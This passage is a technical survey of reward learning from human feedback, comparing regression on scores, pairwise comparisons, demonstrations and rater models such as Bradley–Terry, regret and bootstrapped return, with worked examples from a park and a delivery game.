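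Now suppose that the raters treat both prompts alike, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Value regression uses the whole range from one to six facts, so its estimate of a fact's value has a standard deviation of only 0.24. Value difference regression has just two gaps of one fact each, and each gap contains the errors of two scores, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. That estimate is negative about 16 percent of the time, which makes the method pick the worse responses, while value regression almost never makes this mistake.

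Lee and colleagues proved that neither method is always better for linear models such as this one. Subtraction removes the bias caused by the shifts, but it can increase the random error if responses to the same prompt differ little in the features that matter. If the learner instead chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, their error bound includes a term for the shifts under value regression but not under value difference regression. They also constructed a case in which value regression keeps choosing badly, while value difference regression almost always chooses perfectly given enough prompts.

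Their experiment with language models used 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 responses. Three existing reward models scored the responses, and the researchers fitted linear models to 800 of the prompts. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, value difference regression lost significantly less reward when choosing responses to the other 200 prompts. With 512, it lost 9.7, 13.0 or 24.0 percent less, depending on the reward model. People's scores might shift less from prompt to prompt than a reward model's, because training on comparisons doesn't determine the constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt.

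### Two people who agree on every comparison

A shift that applies equally to every response to a prompt does not affect which response is better, so subtracting it loses nothing the developer needs. But a plain comparison also leaves out how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only comparisons can always find the language model a person likes best.

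Their proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first model gives a better answer to a medical question and the second writes a better birthday poem. Two people value these improvements differently:

| | Gain from the better medical answer | Gain from the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 1 | First |
| Second person | 1 | 10 | Second |

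Both people prefer the first model's medical answer and the second model's poem, so they make the same choice in every comparison within a prompt. A training method that uses only these choices must select the same model for both people, which is the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons do not help, because the two people would agree on those too. The problem also arises with a single rater, because the developer cannot tell which of the two people that rater resembles.

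The proof assumes that the developer has to choose between the two models. If a third model gave both the better medical answer and the better poem, both people would prefer it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The loss fell on average but ended higher than it started for 27 percent of them. Training therefore improved the fit to some comparisons at the expense of others, though a higher loss does not necessarily mean that the model's responses became worse.

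### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters gave hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each answer took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to put the raters on a common scale, then fitted differences in reward to the scaled amounts by least squares. If the amounts are accurate and cover every pair, this method identifies the best model.

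In the most direct test, each method chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. DPO with the amounts chose a preferred model in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 percent for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and DPO with the amounts made the better choice in most of them.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. On new pairs, both methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6 percent with the amounts and 51.1 percent without). When larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style (66.7 against 55.6 percent), as expected from the argument, because the new method gives more weight to the pairs that people care about most. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in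 which a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4, both models lost almost every time, though the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent with the new method.

### Whether choice frequencies show how much people care

A defender of comparisons would say that the impossibility proof leaves out people's mistakes. If the two people in the example made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the first would choose the better medical answer almost every time, but the better poem only 73 percent of the time. The second would show the opposite pattern, so the developer could tell them apart, just as a park rater's mistakes can reveal the flower penalty.

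Whitfill and Slocum dispute that frequencies measure how much people care. Almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and almost everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, so the Bradley–Terry model gives about the same difference in reward. In such cases, the frequency reflects how easy the difference is to see, which can be very easy even when the difference is harmless.

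Their other two objections are less convincing. They point out that datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose one option over the other. But a reward model can combine answers about similar pairs, just as the park learner can combine comparisons of different routes. They also say that the amounts people would pay do not follow the logistic distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies. But that assumption applies to the random errors in comparing a given pair, not to how much pairs differ from one another.

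Zhao and colleagues show that even the exact form of the raters' mistakes matters. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of both values. The better response is then chosen 75 percent of the time whether the two are worth 3 and 1 or 0.3 and 0.1, although the gap is ten times as large in the first case. A developer would have to know in advance which version describes the raters, and choices alone may not reveal it.

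They also prove a stronger limit for comparisons without mistakes. They treat a language model as having several strategies for answering. It learns when to use each one, but cannot pick the ideal strategy for every prompt. For any such model and any training method, some set of true values makes the result worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited comparisons.

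A strategy that is rarely the best but never very bad is especially likely to lose out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that rechecks its reasoning for mistakes. This is sensible if the model cannot tell when it has made one, but the extra text looks unnecessary whenever the first attempt was right. They had a language model rate two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one direct and one that included such backtracking. The rater preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

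Zhao and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up comparisons. An existing voting method limits the loss to a constant factor if it has some numerical judgements as well as comparisons. The number of judgements it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could supply them by saying how strong a particular preference is, or just by flagging especially poor responses.

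## What each method assumes about human rationality

Each method assumes a link between what people value and how they respond. A developer who is wrong about how raters make mistakes can misjudge how much the raters care about an answer. A robot that learns by watching someone cross a park, or by fitting a reward to scores, can go wrong in the same way. These assumed links are easier to compare when they have the same form.

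### Three kinds of response in one formula

In reward-rational choice, the general form proposed by Jeon and colleagues, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × value). To describe a new kind of feedback this way, a designer has to decide which options the person had and which behaviour each option stands for.

The second decision is trivial for comparisons and demonstrations, where the options are themselves trajectories. It takes more thought for an off switch. Pressing the switch stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from then on, while leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat praise as standing for what the robot did, and scolding as standing for what the person had expected it to do.

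One derivation of the exponential formula starts with a person who settles for a good enough option. Suppose the learner knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best by some amount ε on average. Of all the choice probabilities with this average loss, those given by the formula have the highest entropy, so they assume the least beyond what the learner knows. A larger ε means a smaller β, so β describes how much return people lose without identifying the cause. For someone choosing among the three park routes, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.32 and β = 5 to a loss of about 0.007.

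Jeon and colleagues' list of feedback types does not include numerical scores. Scores do fit the formula if the rater values accuracy, though this step is not in their paper. Suppose that reporting the score v for a trajectory with return R has the value −(v − R)². The probability of the score is then

P(v) ∝ exp(−β(v − R)²)

This is a normal distribution with mean R and variance 1/(2β). The weights that make the scores most probable also minimise the sum of squared errors, so this is the same regression that Burchfiel and colleagues use. Scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2 correspond to β = 0.125. If β is infinite, the score equals the return, which is how *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* represents ratings in its formal summary.

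| | Options | Value of an option | What a high β requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Every trajectory the person could perform | Its return | Finding and carrying out one of the best |
| Rater who compares | The two segments on show | Its return | Telling which is better |
| Rater who scores | Every number on the scale | Minus the squared distance from the return | Working out the return |

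The three coefficients have the same name but are not interchangeable. Even the units differ, since a scorer's β multiplies a squared return.

### Recognising a good route and finding one

The argument for learning from human judgements assumes that recognising good behaviour takes less planning and skill than producing it. People should therefore come closer to the best possible response when they judge behaviour than when they demonstrate it, so a method that learns from their judgements can assume less about their rationality.

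For comparisons, the formula supports this. Imagine a larger park with one best route and 1,000 others, each with a return 5 lower. A person with β = 1 who compares the best route with one of the others picks correctly 99.3 percent of the time. If the same person has to walk, the formula gives the best route a probability of only 13 percent, because each of the others is unlikely but there are a thousand of them. To walk the best route as reliably as they recognise it, the person would need a β of 2.4. (The calculation takes the set of options literally. Someone who knows the park may consider only two or three routes, and would then do much better.)

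A comparison method still assumes a form of rationality. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the rater adds up the right rewards and that mistakes depend only on the difference between the two returns. A learner can drop the second assumption if it uses only the order of the routes, but in the original park it then learns only that w2 is below −4. To conclude that w2 is −5, it has to assume that the mistakes follow the formula, and its assumption about the rater is then no weaker than the one it makes about a walker.

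The argument applies less well to scores, because scoring a route takes more than recognising that it is the better one. It applies least well to feedback on single actions, because the person giving it needs the same foresight as a demonstrator.

### Reliability and the scale of the reward

A learner cannot infer how reliable a person is from their choices unless it already knows how large the rewards are. In the park, weights of −1 and −5 with β = 1 predict the same walks and comparisons as weights of −0.5 and −2.5 with β = 2. Collecting more walks or comparisons would not help, because β appears in the formula only multiplied by a return. Scores avoid this problem because they set the scale of the returns. If a scorer becomes less careful, the scores scatter more widely around the returns, but the returns do not shrink.

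With one person and one kind of feedback, the confusion is often harmless, since the ratio between the weights is 5 either way and the robot takes the same route. The value of β matters once the learner combines responses. Suppose it fixes w1 at −1 and considers w2 = −3 and w2 = −5 equally likely. It sees someone walk route B, which is evidence for −3, and then a rater says that A is better than B, which is evidence for −5:

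| β for the walk | β for the comparison | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 to 1 for −5 |
| 5 | 5 | About even |
| 1 | 5 | 68 to 1 for −5 |
| 5 | 1 | 54 to 1 for −3 |

The two responses are the same in every row, but the learner's conclusion depends on whom it assumes to be more reliable. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combined feedback therefore has a separate β for each response. Similarly, a learner that uses one β for several raters gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one.

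### Assuming too much or too little reliability

Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this does harm. Simulated people in small grid worlds gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, and stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. One learner assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from 20 responses to four reward functions it already knew. Both then inferred an unknown reward from five responses. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the robot lost much less return with the estimated β than with β = 1, and did almost as well as with the true β.

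Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. The probability of a given mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. A walk along route B has probability 0.265 under the true weights if β = 1, but 0.007 if β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 therefore treats a single mistake as near-proof that flowers hardly matter. If the assumed β is too low, the learner only stays uncertain for longer than necessary, so Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β well to guess low.

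Part of their theoretical case for this advice is the false claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that best explain the person's choices, whatever β the learner assumes. The park is a counterexample. At β = 1, a walk along route A has probability 0.721 if w2 is −5 but 0.952 if it is −7, so the wrong reward explains perfect behaviour better than the true one.

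Underestimating β can also do harm when there are plenty of answers. Suppose w1 is fixed at −1 and a rater with β = 1 prefers A to B 73 percent of the time, but the learner assumes β = 0.25. To fit that frequency, the learner infers a difference in return of 4 and so estimates w2 as −8. The robot still correctly takes A, but if repairs lengthen A to ten steps, it stays on A when it should switch to B.

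Real people's mistakes are partly systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three biases: undervaluing later rewards, caring mainly about the most intense moment, and being too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. In demonstrations, estimating β helped with the first two biases but not the third. An optimist's β under one reward function did not reliably predict the same person's β under another. Even where estimating β helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

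They then recruited seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each function, the learner estimated β from data on the other four. This improved what it learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. That fits the argument that judging is easier than demonstrating, but the researchers had made demonstrating hard by making the controls slip. They had also told participants which reward to pursue, so nobody could want something different from the designer.

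### When people's mistakes are not random

A bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about what they value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a grid with two prizes and a hole between them. A perfect planner always walks round the hole to the larger prize, whatever the smaller one is worth. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth anything, so only this person's path shows whether the smaller prize has any value.

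To test how generally irrationality can help a learner infer a person's reward, researchers simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each at several strengths, in 20 small random environments. The learner was given the kind and strength of the irrationality. With demonstrations of 30 steps, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

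The effect also appeared in a driving simulator, where the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver was following. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave speed enough weight, and on average this narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

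These results depend on the learner having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had it assume random errors instead, its inferences were sometimes worse than making none. Such a learner, observing the short-sighted person walk to the smaller prize, would infer that this prize is worth nearly as much as the larger one. But in many cases an approximate model was good enough. A learner that was given the kind of bias but not its strength, or that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, often still did much better than one that assumed random errors.

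Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the learner's model of the human can make reward inference fail. Their proof covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to those in the learner's model, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

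In this construction, the person especially favours the exact actions in the data, but only under certain rewards. Because the actions are continuous, the range of favoured actions can be so narrow that it hardly affects the overall probabilities. A real demonstrator like this is hard to imagine, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore prove a second result, which excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, once a change in the reward has started to make an action less likely, more of the same change cannot make it likelier again. If this holds for both the person and the model, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

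(2/c) × (average divergence between person and model)

where c measures how strongly concave the logarithms are. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here averaged over the states that the person visits. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller error.

The guarantee may be very loose. For someone who misjudges how the world responds to actions, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the error in the person's beliefs multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800.

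Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad off to one side, but tended to crash before reaching it because they did not properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these attempts and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the learner inferred where the pad was. But the learner had to infer only one number, and all the models lay on a line between the two pilots, so the test covers only one way the model could be wrong.

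The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest, because they tested different degrees of error in the model of the human. Chan and colleagues found very bad results when the model assumed the wrong kind of mistake, while Hong and colleagues found only mild harm when the model was nearly right. Neither studied raters. Burchfiel and colleagues' bound for scores holds for any pattern of errors up to a given size, which gives some reason to think that scoring is safer in the worst case. However, the bound covers only behaviour that is an average of the scored trajectories.

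### What unlimited feedback leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner could not know even with unlimited feedback and exactly the right model of the person, including β. The paper allows a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, far more freedom than two weights for path and flower steps.

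Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a bonus Φ(s), which the agent collects on arriving and pays back on leaving:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

In the park, this could mean adding 3 to the reward for stepping into a flower bed and subtracting 3 for stepping out. The rewards for single steps change, but the return of every route stays the same. If the starting point were treated the same way, the robot would lose 3 on leaving it without having gained 3 on entering, so every return would fall by 3. That change can be detected from exact scores but not from comparisons.

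| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Demonstrations with exponential errors | Shaping; how reward is divided between chance outcomes; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with no bonus for starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
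| Comparisons of whole trajectories, Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping with the same bonus for all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, no errors | Scale; rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards of single steps in the same order |

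People who err in a known way reveal more about their rewards than people who never err. Most of the remaining ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. The main exception is when the comparisons are error-free and outcomes depend on chance.

The second row gives judges an advantage unrelated to how well they judge. Suppose that a step onto loose gravel ends on the path half the time and in the flowers half the time. Rewards of −1 and −5 for these outcomes have the same average as −3 and −3, so a demonstrator who decides before stepping behaves the same way under both pairs. A rater who sees where the step ended would respond differently to each pair. Suppose the true rewards are −1 and −5, and the robot moves to a park where the gravel always tips it into the flowers. The true reward for the step is then −5, but the demonstrations are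 equally consistent with −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that such demonstrations put no limit on an action's average reward if the probabilities of its outcomes differ in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with where a step ends.

The table describes a best case. The entries for Bradley–Terry errors assume that the learner knows exactly how often the human gives each answer, and Skalse and colleagues stress that other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the rewards in the same way. They also acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely fit either of the first two rows. The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* states that it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour.

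### Better than the demonstrator

If people judge better than they perform, a learner should be able to use their rankings of mediocre demonstrations to outperform all of them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces such a method, T-REX. It fits a neural network reward to ranked demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains an agent on that reward without further feedback. The rankings rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because such a reward could not explain why one demonstration ranks above another.

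To get enough training data from a few demonstrations, T-REX takes short clips from two of them and assumes that the clip from the better demonstration is better. This is sometimes false, since a bad demonstration can contain a good moment. For most of the Atari games, T-REX starts the clip from the better demonstration at the same point as the other clip or later, so that the network learns to reward progress.

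The demonstrations for the main Atari tests were 12 games played by a program at different stages of its training, ranked by their true scores:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Two methods that imitate demonstrations did far worse, and neither matched the best demonstration in any game. The huge Qbert score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration contained, and the learned reward predicted the true score of other games poorly. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner.

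The park example shows why such extrapolation can succeed and why it is risky. Suppose the learner has seen only routes B and C, with B ranked higher, and fixes w1 at −1. The ranking implies that w2 is below −2. The Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as w2 falls, so without a limit on the weights, the estimate falls below −4 and the robot takes A, which is better than both routes it has seen. But the robot would also take A if the true w2 were −3, in which case A would be worse than B.

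Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with weaker performers and weaker judges. With demonstrations by human novices and perfect rankings, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games. With the program's demonstrations and rankings from Mechanical Turk workers, it did so in five of eight games, even though the workers' majority verdicts were right for only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. This is good evidence that a learner can surpass the behaviour it learns from without near-perfect raters. Neither test combined human players with human judges.

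T-REX needs demonstrations that differ in quality and a rough ranking of them. In one test with simulated robots, the demonstrations were ranked by when a learning program had produced them, on the assumption that later attempts were better. For most sets of demonstrations, the results were comparable to those with true rankings. A record of a beginner's practice might therefore replace some of the ranking that a human rater would otherwise do.

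### Combining demonstrations with judgements

A designer can also start an agent with demonstrations and correct it with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games in 2018. Brown and colleagues report that the resulting agent often performed significantly worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons. They attribute this to a part of the training that pushed the agent to value the demonstrator's actions above all others. Their own method competes with this one, but their explanation is plausible because comparisons can correct the reward while the training still assumes that the demonstrator acted well.

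In 2019, Palan and colleagues used the same order for robots in DemPref, which starts with demonstrations and refines the reward with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found some support for this order in simulations where a robot selected the kind of feedback expected to be most informative. The robot did best when it requested demonstrations while it had little information and comparisons later.

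Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option. A demonstration gives the learner more information than a comparison when people are reliable, but less when they are unreliable, even if β is the same for both. An unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random from a large set of options, most of which reveal little about the reward. For a comparison, the learner can pick two trajectories whose ranking would reveal more. In one simulation, people were very poor at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and very good at comparing (β = 10). Assuming β = 1 for both hurt learning, in large part because the learner then requested the wrong type of feedback. In a user study with seven participants, the learner also got better results when it estimated β before choosing its questions.

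When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches the robot off has also decided not to correct it or explain what is wrong. The learner could treat the choice of feedback type as another reward-rational choice, with its own β.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested a wider mixture of feedback types in ten simulated environments, using programs instead of people. The programs gave ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, and corrections that improve on a given segment. They also gave descriptions, which are the average reward of a group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments or groups, far more than most designers could ask people to judge.

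Comparisons were not generally better than other kinds of feedback, which matched or beat them in various environments. The two kinds based on descriptions usually did best. This is unsurprising because a description comes close to telling the learner the reward directly, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. When they added noise, the learner's inferences from ratings and comparisons got worse faster than its inferences from descriptions. But they added similar amounts of noise to the rewards behind ratings and comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more reliable at one than the other.

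One way to combine all six kinds of feedback is to average the predictions of six separate reward models, one for each kind. On HalfCheetah the average did as well as the best single kind, but on the two-legged Walker2d it did no better than a typical one. Giving more weight to the reward models that were more certain of their predictions also failed in some cases. Certainty here means agreement within an ensemble, which is different from β. If a demonstrator always takes route B for the same bad reason, every model in the ensemble will learn the same mistake, and the mistake will get more weight because the models agree.

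## What a rater is judging

The 2017 method assumes that raters compare only the rewards collected within each clip. This is reasonable for whole routes across the park, because every route starts at the same place and ends at the exit. But most of the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used end mid-task. If a clip ends with the robot one step from the exit, a rater may favour it because the robot is so close, even though the robot has not yet earned any reward for that.

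### Equal rewards, different endings

Suppose a straight path has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is a dead end, cell 5 is the exit, and each step has a reward of −1. Two clips each show a robot taking two steps from cell 2. In the first it walks to cell 4, beside the exit, and in the second it walks to the dead end. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the 2017 model predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time, although most people would surely prefer the first.

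Two other models take the rest of the task into account. Write V(s) for the return the robot would get from state s if it acted optimally from then on. On this path, V is minus the number of steps to the exit. If a segment's rewards add up to R, the three models judge it by these quantities:

- summed reward = R
- expected return = R + V(end)
- regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Regret is how much return the robot's actions have lost compared with acting optimally. All three models can use the Bradley–Terry formula, but the regret model uses negative regret in place of the return.

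| Clip | Summed reward | Expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 → 4 (towards the exit) | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 → 1 → 0 (into the dead end) | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| 0 → 1 → 2 (out of the dead end) | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 → 3 (there and back) | −2 | −4 | 2 |

For the first two clips, expected return and regret both differ by 4, so both models predict that 98 percent of answers will favour the robot that ends beside the exit. Their predictions differ for the last two clips. The robot that leaves the dead end makes no mistakes, but it finishes further from the exit than the one that wastes two steps. The expected-return model gives the wasteful robot a 73 percent chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives it 12 percent.

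When outcomes depend on chance, regret uses the average result of each action instead of the actual one. A segment's regret is then the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. If a robot takes the action with the highest expected return and gets a bad result by chance, that step adds no regret.

### People's choices in a delivery game

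*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* introduced the regret model and tested it on people. The researchers taught 143 Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares have a small bonus or penalty.

The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded answers from 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and from 35 others who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

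The van's position clearly influenced their choices. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The regret model also predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model. The last column below converts each model's average loss into the probability that it typically gave to the answer people chose:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
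|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weights fitted to the answers | 0.548 | 58% |

None of these models predicts individual answers well, but the fitted one still shows how much each part of the formula matters, because its weights are estimated from the data. If the summed reward has a weight of 1, the value of the end state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state −0.53. Expected return would give the start state a weight of 0, and regret would give it −1. These people therefore counted where the van ended up almost in full, but counted where it started only about half as much as the regret model assumes.

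The choice of model also affected the policies the learner found. Both models led to near-optimal driving with all 1,812 comparisons. When the researchers split the data into sets of about 90 or 36 comparisons, the regret model led to better policies. With sets of 18, the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest difference between the summed-reward and regret models came from a fault with a known remedy. In the first 1,437 comparisons, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves, so the answers could not determine the constant added to the reward at every step. With random driving scored as 0 and perfect driving as 1, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. The researchers then collected comparisons with clips that ended early, which were enough to fix the summed-reward model.

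### What unlimited comparisons reveal

The same researchers proved that unlimited comparisons by regret determine which policies are optimal. An optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the segments that rank highest are exactly the optimal ones, and their actions are the best in each state. The proof requires only that the rater usually prefers the segment with less regret and has no preference when the regrets are equal, so it does not depend on the exact form of the rater's mistakes.

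Summed reward does not always allow this. The paper proves that there is a third problem, besides those already described with error-free raters and with tasks of varying length. A one-step clip contains no later rewards, so comparing such clips cannot show how heavily the rater discounts the future. Skalse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about summed reward because they allow clips of every length and assume that the form of the rater's errors and the discount factor are known.

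Judging by regret removes the difficulty with the safe action, which is worth 0, and the bet, which loses 10 if it fails. If a win is worth 11, the bet is worth 0.5 on average, so betting has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. If a win is worth 9, playing safe has zero regret and betting has a regret of 0.5. A rater who judges by regret answers differently in the two cases, so the learner can tell which action is better.

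But in the first case, this rater has to prefer a clip where the agent loses 10 to one where it loses nothing. The researchers suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or how a question is asked can influence which they judge.

### The demonstrator's knowledge returns

The regret model also connects comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning. An optimal demonstration has zero regret, the minimum possible, so it implies that the demonstrated segment is either better than or as good as each alternative. The learner cannot tell which, because a state may have several optimal actions and the demonstrator takes only one. This is one source of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

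Demonstrations do not translate into comparisons of summed reward in the same way. Suppose cell 1 of the path contains a coin worth 1, so the net reward for stepping there is 0. The clip that ends in the dead end now has a summed reward of −1, which is higher than the optimal clip's −2.

This connection weakens the argument that judging requires less of a person than performing. To judge by regret, a rater has to know how well the robot could have done from the start of the clip and how well it could still do from the end. The rater must therefore know how the world responds to actions and plan well with that knowledge, as a near-optimal demonstrator must. The rater also has to want what the designer wants. Judging removes only one of the four assumptions about demonstrators, that the person can carry out the plan.

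How much foresight a rater needs depends on where the clips start and end. The three park routes have regrets of 0, 1 and 4. They all start at the same place and finish at the exit, so their regrets differ by exactly as much as their returns, and a rater can compare them without planning anything. Cutting the films into short clips saves viewing time, but the rater then has to imagine the rest of the route.

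Even so, a rater does not need to be as precise as a demonstrator. A rater who sees a van driving towards a sheep can reject the clip, even if they could not find the best route to the destination. The researchers designed the delivery game to make bad behaviour easy to spot and optimal behaviour hard to work out, and regret still predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

The learner also has to plan, because the optimal values change each time it adjusts the reward and it has to estimate them again, as in inverse reinforcement learning. In the delivery game, the researchers reduced this work by using a set of policies prepared in advance, but they expect estimating the values to be difficult in complex tasks. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, in which the rater has to understand only what happens under the policy being evaluated, not the optimal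 policy.

### Judging by what the rater expects

Raters can also be wrong about what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its summed reward plus the return they expect afterwards. This has the same form as expected return, but V is now the rater's own estimate of future return, whether or not it is correct.

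Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a gate at the dead end leads to the exit in one step. The rater then expects a further return of −1 from cell 0, the same as from cell 4, and considers the first two clips on the path equally good. If a learner assumes that the rater is judging regret, and its model of the environment has no gate, it can explain this answer only by wrongly assigning reward to the dead end. A robot trained on that reward could learn to go there.

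A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits two functions to the rater's answers, one for the rewards and one for the rater's expectations. It can attribute the dead end's appeal to those expectations and still find that each step carries the same penalty. If two clips end in the same cell, the expectations cancel out and the comparison depends only on the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under three conditions. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences between complete futures. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Finally, a clip must have no lasting effect on the imagined future.

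The test of the method used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated people with the same goal. One believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but reasonable accuracy required roughly 15,000 comparisons when the clips in each pair ended in different cells, and fewer when they ended in the same cell. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the test does not show that real people do.

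Marklund and Van Roy also worked out when a learner finds a suitable reward if it has unlimited comparisons but may have the wrong model of the rater:

| The rater judges by | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
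| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does well because it includes summed reward as a special case, in which the rater expects no further reward. But no learner in the table succeeds if the rater judges by regret and has wrong beliefs, so it matters whether people compare a robot's actions with the best it could have done. In the delivery game, they seem to have done so about halfway. That experiment cannot show how people judge when their beliefs are wrong, because the researchers taught the participants how the game works.

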